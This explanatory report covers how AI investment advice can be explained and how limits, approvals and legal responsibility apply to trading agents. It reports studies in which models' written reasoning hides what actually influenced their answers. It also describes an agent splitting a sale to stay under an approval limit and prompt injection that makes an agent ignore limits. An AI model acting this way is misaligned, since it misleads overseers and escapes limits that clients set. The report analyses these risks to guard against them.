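To explain the $12,000 sale, the household's screen showed the possible gains and losses. A service can also use several methods to explain how its software arrived at the advice. The right method depends on what the reader has to do next.

A client has to decide whether to accept, change or refuse the advice. An adviser reviewing the software's work is looking for mistakes. An auditor, perhaps two years later, needs to find out what the software did and whether it followed the firm's rules. A friendly paragraph might be all the client wants, but the auditor can't use it to redo the software's calculations.

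Each use of an explanation needs its own test. For clients, the firm can check whether an explanation leads more of them to accept good advice and refuse bad advice. For advisers, it can plant errors in sample files and count how many the advisers find. For auditors, it can give the record to someone who wasn't involved and see whether they reach the same recommendation.

### One recommendation explained five ways

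Suppose a service uses this rule to set the percentage of a client's portfolio that goes into stock:

recommended stock share = 20 + years to retirement + 5 × risk score

A higher risk score means the client can tolerate larger losses. The average client, with 20 years to retirement and a score of 4, gets 60% in stock. Another client, with 10 years to retirement and a score of 5, gets 55%. On a $200,000 portfolio, the difference is $10,000 of stock.

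| Kind of explanation | What the second client's explanation could say | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| General account of the method | "We start at 20%, then add one point per year to retirement and five per point of risk score." | Deciding whether to use the service |
| Contribution of each input | Compared with the average client, the time to retirement contributes −10 points and the risk score +5. | Finding errors |
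| Counterfactual (what would change the advice) | "With 15 years to retirement, we would recommend 60%." | Deciding what to do, or which fact to correct |
| Statement of uncertainty | "If your risk score were one point higher or lower, we would recommend 60% or 50%." | Deciding how closely to check |
| Written rationale | "You will retire sooner than most clients, so we suggest slightly less stock, although you are comfortable with risk." | Giving the client a quick summary |

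The contributions help an adviser find errors because they show which facts mattered. Suppose the client is 20 years from retirement, but someone typed 10. The system would recommend 55% instead of 65%, so the client would hold $20,000 too little in stock. An adviser who sees only "55%" may find it reasonable, but one who sees −10 for the time to retirement and knows the client is 45 will probably notice the mistake.

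Each factor's contribution depends on who the client is compared with. The average client with 10 years to retirement and a score of 4 would get 50%. Compared with that person, the time to retirement contributes nothing and the risk score still adds 5 points, so the same 55% now looks high. The screen should therefore state which comparison it uses.

A chart of contributions cannot show a fact that the rule ignores, so it would look the same whether or not the client needed $15,000 for a new roof. A plain list of the facts the software used, like the one that helped people in the product-demand experiment, makes the omission easier to spot.

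Counterfactuals are useful to a client who is still choosing a retirement date. But if a counterfactual shows that a risk score of 6 would also raise the recommendation to 60% stock, a client who simply wants more stock learns which answer to change. The service could limit its counterfactuals to facts such as the retirement date, and ask about risk again only if something in the client's life has changed.

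The rule's arithmetic is exact, so a statement of uncertainty has to be about the inputs or about whether the rule suits the client. If the client might easily have scored 4 or 6 on another day, selling stock to move from 57% to 55% is probably not worth a tax bill. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people matched their reliance on an AI to the quality of its suggestions significantly better when they were shown how certain it was. Written explanations made no significant difference.

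The auditor needs the result, the two inputs and the version of the rule. With those, anyone can check that 20 + 10 + 25 is 55, even after the firm has updated its software.

### When the inputs interact

Most machine-learning models are more complicated than a sum, so another program has to estimate what each input contributed. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) describes the two most popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME creates many cases similar to the client's, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the closest cases the most weight. SHAP takes a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team and applies it to the model's inputs.

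Suppose the service changes its rule to

recommended stock share = 20 + (years to retirement × risk score) ÷ 2

The average client still gets 60%, but the client with 10 years and a score of 5 now gets 45%. The size of each contribution depends on which input changes first:

| Order of changes | Time to retirement | Risk score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time first, then score | −20 | +5 | −15 |
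| Score first, then time | −25 | +10 | −15 |
| Average of the two | −22.5 | +7.5 | −15 |

In this simplified version, SHAP would report the averages. They add up correctly, but they don't show what would happen if one fact changed. Moving this client's retirement from 10 to 20 years away would raise the recommendation by 25 points, not 22.5, to 70%. A client who wants to know what would change the advice needs a counterfactual, because a chart of contributions may give the wrong answer.

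### Why a written rationale may not match the advice

A language model produces both its advice and its reasons by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. If it recommends 55% in stocks and then explains why, it is writing a plausible explanation for an answer it has already given. Nothing in this process checks the explanation against the internal calculations that produced the 55%. Asking for the reasons first helps somewhat, because the answer can then build on them, but other details in the prompt may still influence the answer without appearing in the reasons.

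Some of those details shouldn't matter, such as the gender labels and unrelated pictures that influenced models in the experiments described earlier. A rationale about age and retirement could sound equally sensible whether or not such details influenced the model.

Researchers have tested this directly on other tasks. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning included that fact only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a firm would need to test its own model to find out.

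A firm can test a rationale by changing facts about the client. If the model's stated reason for recommending less stock is that retirement is 10 years away, the firm can change the 10 to 20 and run the prompt again. If the advice stays the same, the stated reason was probably wrong. The rationale is also incomplete if changing only the client's name changes the advice. The firm needs to run each version many times because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

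It is safer to have a fixed rule calculate the 55% and use the language model only to put the contributions into words. The model may still describe them badly, but a program can check whether the numbers in the text match the rule's.

Clients are unlikely to catch a bad rationale by themselves. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. However, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that inconsistencies in a chatbot's explanation affect how much people rely on its answer.

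Showing the underlying facts may help too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while those who made more use of the evidence reported relying on the AI less. The link with explanations was weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have looked at the evidence more. Still, a client who sees "10 years to retirement" beside the rationale might notice if the number is wrong.

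### Do explanations make people accept advice?

Early experiments suggested that even a minimal explanation could. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), Ben David, Resheff and Tron had 449 Americans run a virtual lemonade stand for 14 days, for a few cents of real money per sale. Each day the players saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then chose how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser suggested a number, which they could take or ignore.

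The researchers randomly assigned players to five groups, which differed only in how the game described the adviser. One group heard that the advice came from a human expert. The other four heard that it came from an algorithm, with one of these explanations:

- no explanation
- a statement that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands
- the same statement, plus the player's previous sales and market demand
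- the statement about several years of data, plus a claim of "90 percent certainty"

On the first day of advice, 73% of players who had read about the 90% certainty took it, compared with an average of 57% for the other descriptions of the algorithm. The advice was then perfect until day 7, when it told everyone to make ten cups and there was no demand. The next day, the share who took the advice fell by 41% among players with no explanation, 21% among those who had read about the certainty, and 16% among those who had read about their sales and market demand.

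The smaller drops helped players because the advice became accurate again. But the same explanations might also have kept players relying on an adviser that was really broken. The explanations also didn't describe how the advice was made, since the researchers had set it to match the demand that would occur. The results after the error are tentative, because Ben David and colleagues made many comparisons and these differences were barely statistically significant.

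The certainty figure was also limited because it was 90% every day. It could make people more confident in general but couldn't help them identify which day's advice to doubt. A warning that appears only when the software's certainty is lower would be more useful to a client.

*Financial education and digital asset management* (Litterscheidt and Streich, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment at the University of Munich in April 2019 in which investors were taught about the principles behind a robo-adviser's algorithm. These investors became more willing to delegate to it. They also diversified more when they invested on their own, so they seem to have learned something as well as being persuaded.

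The lesson led people to make more cautious choices but to describe themselves as less averse to risk. That could cause trouble for a service that relies on a questionnaire. Under the first rule above, if a lesson raised a client's risk score by one point, the recommended stock share would rise by five points, although the client might now want less in stocks. A service could avoid this by asking about risk before it explains its method, or by testing both orders.

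Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and more recent evidence from real clients is less encouraging. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) ran a 105-day experiment inside a leading French robo-adviser, covering 4,645 savings contracts. The service recommended one of nine risk levels. Some clients, chosen at random, also saw a chart of what had typically mattered for people at that level, such as how long they planned to invest and how they felt about risk.

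Clients accepted the recommended level for 55.3% of the contracts with the chart and 54.6% of those without it. A rough calculation puts the chart's true effect between a decrease of about 2 percentage points and an increase of about 3.5, so the experiment rules out a large effect on acceptance. The Korean pension experiment didn't detect an effect from its short explanation either.

Many of the French clients may have made up their minds beforehand. Clients changed the risk level on 2,093 contracts, and on 1,645 of those they chose a higher one. Nearly three-quarters of the clients who rejected a level with 70% in stock chose the level with 100%. An explanation of the recommended level doesn't address the choice of a client who already wants to hold only stock. A figure showing how much an all-stock portfolio could lose might be more relevant.

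The chart was accurate because it came directly from the service's scoring method. But it showed averages for everyone at the same level, not how the client's own answers had affected the result, so clients couldn't use it to find a mistake in those answers. The data also cover only signed contracts, so they can't show whether the chart led some people to give up before signing or persuaded others to stay.

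### Counting the same fact twice

An explanation can make decisions worse even when it is accurate and people read it. Bauer and colleagues tested this with 607 laypeople in an investment game. Each investor could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a stranger, a real person who had already decided whether to repay. Investors who lent the money ended up with 20 units if the stranger repaid and nothing otherwise.

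The investors saw 10 facts about each borrower, such as how patient or competitive they were. They first made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and finally decided on the original 10 borrowers again without the AI. A comparison group saw only the predictions, while the other group also saw colored bars, calculated with LIME, showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction.

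These were the shares of decisions that earned the investor the most money:

| | Before the AI | With the AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations lowered accuracy mainly by changing investors' decisions about very competitive borrowers. The bars showed that competitiveness counted against a borrower, which many investors already believed. When the AI predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay anyway, investors who saw the bars refused to lend 47% of the time, compared with 21% for investors who saw only the prediction. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so these investors were in effect counting it twice.

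An adviser could easily do the same with the client who gets 55% stock. The adviser might see −10 for the time to retirement, think "that's very soon" and lower the recommendation to 50%. But the rule has already subtracted those ten points, so the client would end up with $10,000 too little in stock. A note saying "the 55% already includes this" might help, although Bauer and colleagues didn't test one.

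The explanations also had some effect after the AI was gone. Investors continued to put more weight on competitiveness and patience, where the explanations had agreed with their existing views. The bars had shown that agreeableness, the trait investors initially considered most important, hardly mattered. Investors gave it less weight while the bars were on the screen, but then returned to their old view.

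Professional experience didn't prevent this. In a second study, 153 German property experts estimated apartment prices. Those who saw SHAP explanations changed their beliefs about what a balcony or a location was worth by an average of €299 per square metre, compared with €165 for those who saw only the AI's price. Experts who were confident in their beliefs learned more from explanations that confirmed those beliefs than from ones that contradicted them, while less confident experts showed no such pattern.

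For a firm, this is a reason to ask advisers what they think matters before showing them the contributions, and then to point out where the two differ. It is also a reason to check the work advisers later do without the AI, because they can pick up lasting bad habits from an explanation.

### Does it help to ask questions?

Aksu and colleagues concluded from their 13 studies of financial professionals that only interactive explanations helped people make sense of an AI's output. Such explanations are appealing because a client could ask about a chart they don't understand, but understanding advice doesn't necessarily mean knowing when to reject it.

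*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the second ability. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got the advice with no explanation. The other groups could explore five kinds of explanation, including contributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing an applicant's details to see whether the prediction changed.

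The explanations came through a dashboard or one of three chatbots. The first chatbot offered a menu of questions, and the second also referred to the reasons people had given for their own decisions. The third ran on GPT-4 and answered questions that users phrased in their own words.

| Explanation | Right final answers | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong |
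|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chatbot with a menu | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot that also used their reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone. The clearest effect, shown in the last column, is that being able to explore the explanations made people much more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. This happened most with the GPT-4 chatbot.

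The averages also allow a rough estimate of appropriate reliance. People with no explanation rejected about 24% of the AI's right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones. People with the GPT-4 chatbot rejected about 13% of the right ones and 7% of the wrong ones. They were less critical of the AI's recommendations overall, especially the wrong ones.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. As evidence, people who used the GPT-4 chatbot were significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the facts that had most influenced the AI. They also took the longest, an average of 62 minutes for the whole study, compared with 22 for people who got no explanation. That is about four extra minutes per loan, and an adviser with 80 recommendations to check could hardly spare that much time on each.

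The experiment doesn't fully settle the question. No group received a fixed explanation, so it can't show whether interactive explanations are better than fixed ones. Most participants were laypeople who knew nothing about the applicants beyond what the AI knew, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their registered plan. But the results do contradict the simple claim that letting people question an AI protects them from its mistakes.

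Explanations may also discourage follow-up questions, as they did in earlier research described in *Is That Clear?* (2026). Sources had the same effect, but they helped people reject wrong answers. The paper also describes a study in which questions designed to make people reason about an answer improved their ability to spot flawed claims. So the system may help clients more by asking them questions than by waiting for them to ask.

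The household would probably benefit most from an interaction that lets it add the roof to the facts behind the advice. A chatbot that only explains the reasons for the old recommendation gives the household more to read without correcting the mistake.

A firm could compare types of explanation by giving one group of clients a fixed explanation, another a chatbot they can question, a third a list of facts they can correct, and a fourth no explanation. Each group should review practice cases, including some with missing facts or wrong recommendations. The firm could then count how many of these mistakes each group catches and how many sound recommendations it rejects.

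## Setting limits and legal responsibility for AI that can trade

An agent that trades on its own explains each trade after making it, when the household can no longer refuse. The household therefore has to decide beforehand what to rule out. It can do this in a mandate, a standing instruction that sets what the agent may do without asking.

### Writing the mandate

Suppose the household lets an agent rebalance alone up to $5,000 a day. The mandate needs more than that figure:

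| Part of the mandate | The household's version |
|---|---|
| Permitted assets | The stock fund and bond fund it already owns, with no borrowing and no transfers out |
| Purpose | Return to 60% stock when the share is two points off |
| Size | Sales of up to $5,000 a day |
| Approval needed | Larger sales, sales that trigger tax, large stock purchases after a fall, any new target |
| Records | The rule, holdings, prices and reason for each trade |
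| Power to stop | Either partner, at any time, without giving a reason |

The drift that triggers a trade and the dollar limit on trades without approval have to be set together. Under the five-point rule in the earlier example, the agent's first sale would have been about $9,700. With a $5,000 limit, the agent would have needed approval every time, so the household would have delegated nothing. On a $200,000 portfolio, $5,000 corresponds to 2.5 points of drift. A two-point trigger is below that level, and the first sale during the rise would have been about $3,600.

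The mandate also has to define what counts towards the $5,000. Rebalancing involves a sale and a purchase, so a $12,000 correction creates $24,000 of trading. Counting only sales is simplest. Counting the net change would be a mistake, because an agent could sell $5,000 of stock and buy it back every day, running up trading costs with a net change of zero.

The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) describes an international call for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. "Ask before any sale that incurs tax" is a better trigger than "ask if you are unsure," because a program can check whether a sale incurs tax, whereas a model can be confident and wrong.

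A trading limit is more reliable in the brokerage's order system than in the agent's instructions alone. The agent may misread its instructions, or hidden commands on a web page may cause it to ignore the limit (an attack known as prompt injection). The order system blocks any order that breaks the limit, even if the agent submits it.

### Splitting the $12,000 sale

The household switches the agent on when stock is already at 66%, so the $12,000 sale needs approval. But the agent could sell $5,000 on Monday, $5,000 on Tuesday and $2,000 on Wednesday without breaking the daily limit or getting the household's approval.

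The agent could do this without intending to evade the limit. If its instructions are to get back to 60% and to sell no more than $5,000 a day, it could easily interpret the second as a limit only on how fast it sells. Large institutions split orders because a huge sale pushes down the price, but selling $12,000 won't move the price of a broad fund.

Whether the split is acceptable depends on why the household set the limit. If the aim was to slow down mistakes, the split is harmless, since the household has until Wednesday to notice. If the aim was to keep large changes for itself, the split defeats it. A rule for the second aim looks at the whole job before the first order. The agent must ask if

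total sale needed to reach the target > $5,000

The total here is $12,000, so the agent asks on Monday and sells nothing until it has an answer. The household then approves the whole sale once, and the agent can make it in a single order.

This rule doesn't catch an agent that keeps finding new reasons to sell a little. A second rule covers that case:

unapproved sales in the past 30 days + proposed sale ≤ $5,000

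With only the daily limit, an agent could sell $105,000, more than half the portfolio, in a month of 21 trading days. The 30-day limit should apply to the whole account, not to each agent separately, or two agents could sell twice as much.

Many small sales can still be legitimate. If an agent had rebalanced constantly while stocks rose 29%, it would have sold about $11,400 in tiny amounts to maintain a target the household had chosen. If the rise took a year, the sales would average less than $1,000 a month and need no approval. If it took only two months, the agent would have to ask for approval, which seems right for such an unusual market.

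American banks must report a customer's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in a day, even if each one is smaller. Splitting transactions to avoid the report is a crime, but prosecutors have to show that the customer meant to avoid it. A household can hardly establish why a model split its trades, so its limit on the model's trading should depend only on the totals.

### Keeping records and stopping the agent

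A list of completed trades would show three permitted sales but not the $12,000 decision that led to them. The record should include the rule, the holdings, the prices, the total the agent was working towards and, if the household gave approval, what it saw.

Han argues that standard precautions leave gaps. A firm can fix the version of a model it rents, but the provider may still change other parts of the system around it. Logging the final answer doesn't preserve the steps that led to it. American investment advisers must keep most required records for five years, which is probably longer than they will be able to rerun the same hosted model. Han therefore proposes that firms renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the way agents are arranged or the available evidence changes materially. If the household switches to a different AI model, it should turn approvals back on until the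 new one has handled a few trades.

An alert is of little use unless someone reads it and can act on it. In 2012, an internal system at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent staff 97 emails pointing to a software fault before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The household's limits determine how much can go wrong before the household notices. An agent that wrongly sells $5,000 a day for five trading days will have sold $25,000, which costs $1,250 in tax at the tax rate and proportion of gain used earlier. The 30-day limit would cap the mistaken sales at $5,000 and the tax at $250.

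A rule that automatically stops the agent if the portfolio falls 10% would shut it down just before the plan called for buying stock, because a 30% fall in stock takes the portfolio down 18%. It is better to stop the agent if it places an order outside its rule or leaves the portfolio further from its target. Stopping the agent also has to include cancelling its open orders.

### What live services allow

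According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can place trades only in its dedicated account, but it can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once an outside AI provider has this data, that provider's terms govern it.

The dedicated account limits how much money the agent can trade only if the customer keeps most of the money elsewhere. For the agent to rebalance the whole $200,000, the household would have to move all of it into that account. The account is also a self-directed individual account, apparently an ordinary taxable one, whereas the household could most safely do without approvals in a retirement account.

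Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* initially limits agents to buying and holding shares, without bets on falling prices, and says more types of asset will follow. The company's card for agents has a spending limit. According to *Agentic Credit Card*, a customer can approve every purchase or rely on a monthly cap alone.

Robinhood (2026) turned on approval of each trade by default for the ready-made agents it announced in September, but customers can switch it off at any time. It also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent can carry out around the clock. Customers who want an agent to trade while they sleep have an obvious reason to switch approvals off. Agents were already using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times for each of the 150,000 accounts. Most of those uses are probably requests for data rather than orders, but nobody could approve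 each step at that rate.

Arca, an American wealth manager, sets a much stricter limit. In Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People*, an interview published on 31 October 2026, its lead AI engineer, Aman Singh, explains that agents analyse a client's finances and propose solutions, while human advisers handle trades and all other movements of money. The restrictions are "fully deterministic", meaning that fixed code, rather than the model, enforces them.

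A task at Arca can take up to ten days and involve many handoffs. The firm keeps a memory for each client that records what has happened, what comes next and who is responsible for each action. Neely (2026) adds in *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* that the agents can't sell assets or write to clients, but notes that these are the company's own claims. Nobody has published a test of how well these limits work.

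InvestmentNews' *AI-enabled RIA Arca raises $64M, works with an Anthropic client* reports that Arca charges 0.50% to 1.50% of assets a year for a human adviser, which would be $1,000 to $3,000 for the household.

These services go well beyond what British firms reported in 2024. In that year's Bank of England and FCA survey, which Sisodia summarises, 75% of firms already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. Foundation models, the general-purpose kind behind today's agents, accounted for only 17% of uses, so the survey's figure of 2% for fully autonomous uses shouldn't be used as an estimate for late 2026.

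### When approval is only a signature

An adviser can have the final say on every trade and still decide very little. *Our Investment in Arca* (2026), by Arca's lead investor, General Catalyst, describes agents doing most of the preparation while the adviser keeps the last 5% to 10% of the work. Arca's founder hopes this will let advisers serve three or four times as many clients.

Suppose an adviser goes from 150 households to 600. In a calm month, the plans needing approval may arrive a few at a time. After a sharp fall in the market, nearly every household needs rebalancing in the same week. Even if the adviser spends all 40 working hours on approvals, each plan gets four minutes instead of the earlier 16, which is hardly enough time to phone a client and ask about a lost job.

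More time wouldn't solve the problem Neely raises. When an adviser receives a finished plan, the agent has already selected the evidence and ranked the options, so the adviser works within the agent's framing of the decision. If the agent compares selling $12,000 of stock with selling $10,000, the adviser may never consider keeping all of it and using new savings to buy bonds. A person may never see problems that the agent doesn't flag.

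A firm can test an approval step by checking what the adviser can still change. The adviser should be able to see the client's original facts, add an option, refuse the trade, and delay it without having to justify the delay to a sales manager. The firm can also have advisers work through a sample of cases themselves before they see the agent's plan. If their answers often include options the agent left out, the firm has found a problem it could not have detected from approval rates.

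Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks, suggests tracking how often people correct an agent. He also advises showing reviewers what information the agent used, so that their review "doesn't become a rubber stamp". Both suggestions appear in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), a Newsweek interview unrelated to the FCA's Mills Review.

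The correction rate is ambiguous, though. If advisers reject one plan in 500, the agent may be excellent or the advisers may have stopped reading. Firms can find out which by planting errors, like those used to test explanations. An adviser who approves a planted sale of $120,000 instead of $12,000 is signing plans without checking them, even if the job is to review them.

Few advisory firms seem to have dealt with this. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that firms are using more AI than ever but few have clear policies on human oversight.

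### Advice, management and self-directed trading

In the EU, the UK and the US, a firm's legal duties depend more on the service it provides than on how sophisticated its software is. Firms that recommend investments or manage portfolios must consider whether their decisions suit the client, while firms that only carry out a client's own orders usually have lighter duties.

Agents blur this line because one conversation can move from information to a recommendation to a trade. Davies (2026) stresses in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary* that the FCA regulates activities, not technologies. Software that explains a type of savings account gives information. If it studies a household's finances and recommends selling $12,000 of a particular fund, that looks much more like advice, and selling the fund under a standing instruction looks like management.

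### The European Union

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that advise clients or manage portfolios to find out about each client's knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and risk tolerance. The detailed rules under it specify that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. When a firm advises a client to switch investments, it must also be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs, so the household's adviser would have to weigh the $600 tax bill before recommending the sale.

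The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, applied these duties to AI in a May 2024 statement. A firm's management body remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots for their work, whether or not senior management knows.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if another law allows them. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene and contest the result. Refusing someone credit clearly counts as significant, but a routine sale under a mandate the client signed probably doesn't, and one of these exceptions would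 often cover it anyway.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions can also apply when a bank employee simply passes on a computer's answer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The EU AI Act lists two financial uses of AI as high-risk: assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Listed systems will need oversight by people who can interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. Investment advice and portfolio rebalancing are not on the list, so an agent that only rebalances the household's funds would fall mainly under the investment rules,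 even after that date.

### The United Kingdom

British rules keep the principle that automation doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility for suitability. Since 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A firm that knows its clients approve trades within two seconds would have trouble arguing that their mistakes were unforeseeable.

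The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) highlights its reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The FCA's statement followed the Mills Review, which warned about overloaded reviewers.

The regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in the area that person ran and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers are therefore not automatically liable for everything an AI agent does. Giving one adviser 600 plans to approve in a week might well count as a failure to take reasonable steps.

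The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more solely automated decisions than before, provided that people can learn about a significant decision, challenge it and get a human to intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a person's signature may not be enough to avoid these limits in the UK either.

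### The United States

American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must give advice in the client's best interest and deal honestly with conflicts of interest. Under Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, brokers must also act in the best interest of ordinary customers when they recommend an investment or strategy. The brokers' duty arises from the recommendation, so it generally doesn't cover a customer who chooses and places an order alone.

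Under Robinhood's terms, the account an agent trades in is self-directed and all investment decisions belong to the customer. Robinhood says it does not supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the outside agents. But American securities law voids agreements that waive its protections, so if a regulator or court decided that a broker had made a recommendation, the disclaimer wouldn't remove the broker's duty. The argument that the broker made a recommendation is probably stronger for an agent it builds into its own app than for one the customer brings.

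Brokers also can't sign away their duty to control the orders they send to market. An SEC rule requires them to have automatic checks that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look like errors. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million under that rule, although nobody had intended the faulty trades. These checks protect the broker and the market, but they don't account for the household's $5,000 limit.

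The SEC has no rules specific to trading agents. In June 2025, it withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that the head of the SEC's investment management division has told advisers not to wait for guidance. Existing duties apply in the meantime.

A separate SEC proposal could make it easier for advisers to trade without asking clients first. It would ensure that discretionary trading doesn't trigger the strict rules for firms that have custody of client assets, according to *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (Shaw, 2026). The proposal concerns advisers generally, but a firm that let an AI agent use its trading authority could benefit from it.

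FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, applies its existing rules on supervision and communications to AI. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their AI controls for 2027. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* describes a letter in which Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC's chairman for a clearer answer on who is responsible, raising both brokers' duties and the accountability of AI developers. A developer whose model gives personal investment advice for pay might count as an adviser, but American law has not settled when that happens.

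### Responsibility and control

One reason to always hold a person or firm responsible is that software has no money to compensate a client for losses and no licence that can be revoked. If a firm could blame its AI agent, it would also have less reason to test it, and the client would have nobody to sue. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, and ordered the airline to pay.

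Rules that depend on intent make the problem worse. Fraud in American securities law generally requires scienter, meaning that someone knew of the deception or intended it. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace this requirement if an AI agent commits a financial crime with no person behind it. Holding the firm responsible regardless of intent would close that gap, but it would also punish some firms that had taken every sensible precaution.

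The objection is that the nearest human may have had no real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator takes the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. An adviser with four minutes for each plan is in that position. A Robinhood customer is too, to some extent, because they must monitor an agent that the company warns may be hard to stop in real time.

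Both arguments can be right if the law separates compensating the client from blaming an individual. The firm that designed the process and earns money from it can compensate the client, then try to recover the cost from its supplier. An adviser should face discipline only for a mistake they had the time, information and authority to prevent. The British "reasonable steps" test for senior managers comes fairly close to this standard.

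Suppose an agent sells $120,000 of the household's stock when it should have sold $12,000. In a taxable account, the extra $108,000 of sales would add about $5,400 in tax. If the brokerage had promised to enforce the $5,000 limit and its system failed, the brokerage should pay. If an adviser approved the order in a week with 600 others, the advisory firm should pay, and the adviser's own fault depends on whether a careful person could have caught the extra zero in four minutes. If the household had written the limit only in its instructions to an outside agent and switched approvals off, the household would bear the loss under Robinhood's terms. The household chose those settings but could not inspect the model. The company that built the model would pay nothing unless a court or regulator decided otherwise.

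## Comparing findings across studies

A firm that consults research before choosing a screen or an approval limit will find seemingly conflicting results on whether people follow AI advice or resist it. Often both results are right, because the researchers measured different things.

### One result, three headlines

Suppose ten investors each hold 40% of their portfolio in stocks, and software recommends 60% to all of them. Six move to 50%, and four change nothing.

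| Measure | Calculation | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision rate | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% | "Most investors act on AI advice" |
| Mean weight on advice | (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) ÷ 10 | 0.3 | "Investors trust themselves more than AI" |
| Full acceptance | 0 ÷ 10 | 0% | "No investor accepts AI's recommendation" |

All three figures are correct, and a reader who has only one of them can't work out the others. If three investors had moved to 60% and seven had changed nothing, the mean weight would still be 0.3, but the rates of revision and full acceptance would both be 30%. In either case, the average stock allocation ends up at 46%.

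None of the figures shows that the advice caused the changes, because people may also change their minds when they reconsider without advice. If ten similar investors did so and ended up at 42% on average, the advice would account for only four of the six points.

Real data can produce the same spread. In the Korean pension experiment, 81% of people revised their portfolios and pass-through was 37%. Choi and colleagues also report a mean weight on advice of 0.51 among those who revised and 0.41 among everyone, and a 21% fall in the average distance between people's portfolios and the recommendation. The fall in distance is the smallest figure partly because people also made changes the AI hadn't suggested. Portfolios also moved slightly closer to the recommendation their owners never saw, because both recommendations lay in roughly the same direction from most people's starting portfolios.

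### Seven checks

Different papers can report the same experiment, so it helps to check for this before comparing their findings. Holzmeister and colleagues split their Swedish experiment into two papers during revision, and an earlier working paper covers both. A reader who treats the three papers as separate studies could easily count the same participants three times.

The next step is to check seven things in turn:

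1. What people chose. Delegating a decision, revising a portfolio and quitting a service are different acts. A client may take every suggestion from software they would never allow to trade alone.
2. The comparator. This may be a human adviser, the person's own judgement, different advice or none. In the 2019 experiments that gave algorithm appreciation its name, the effect weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It can also matter whether people judge a human and an algorithm side by side, as they did in *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), or see only one of them, as the Swedes did.
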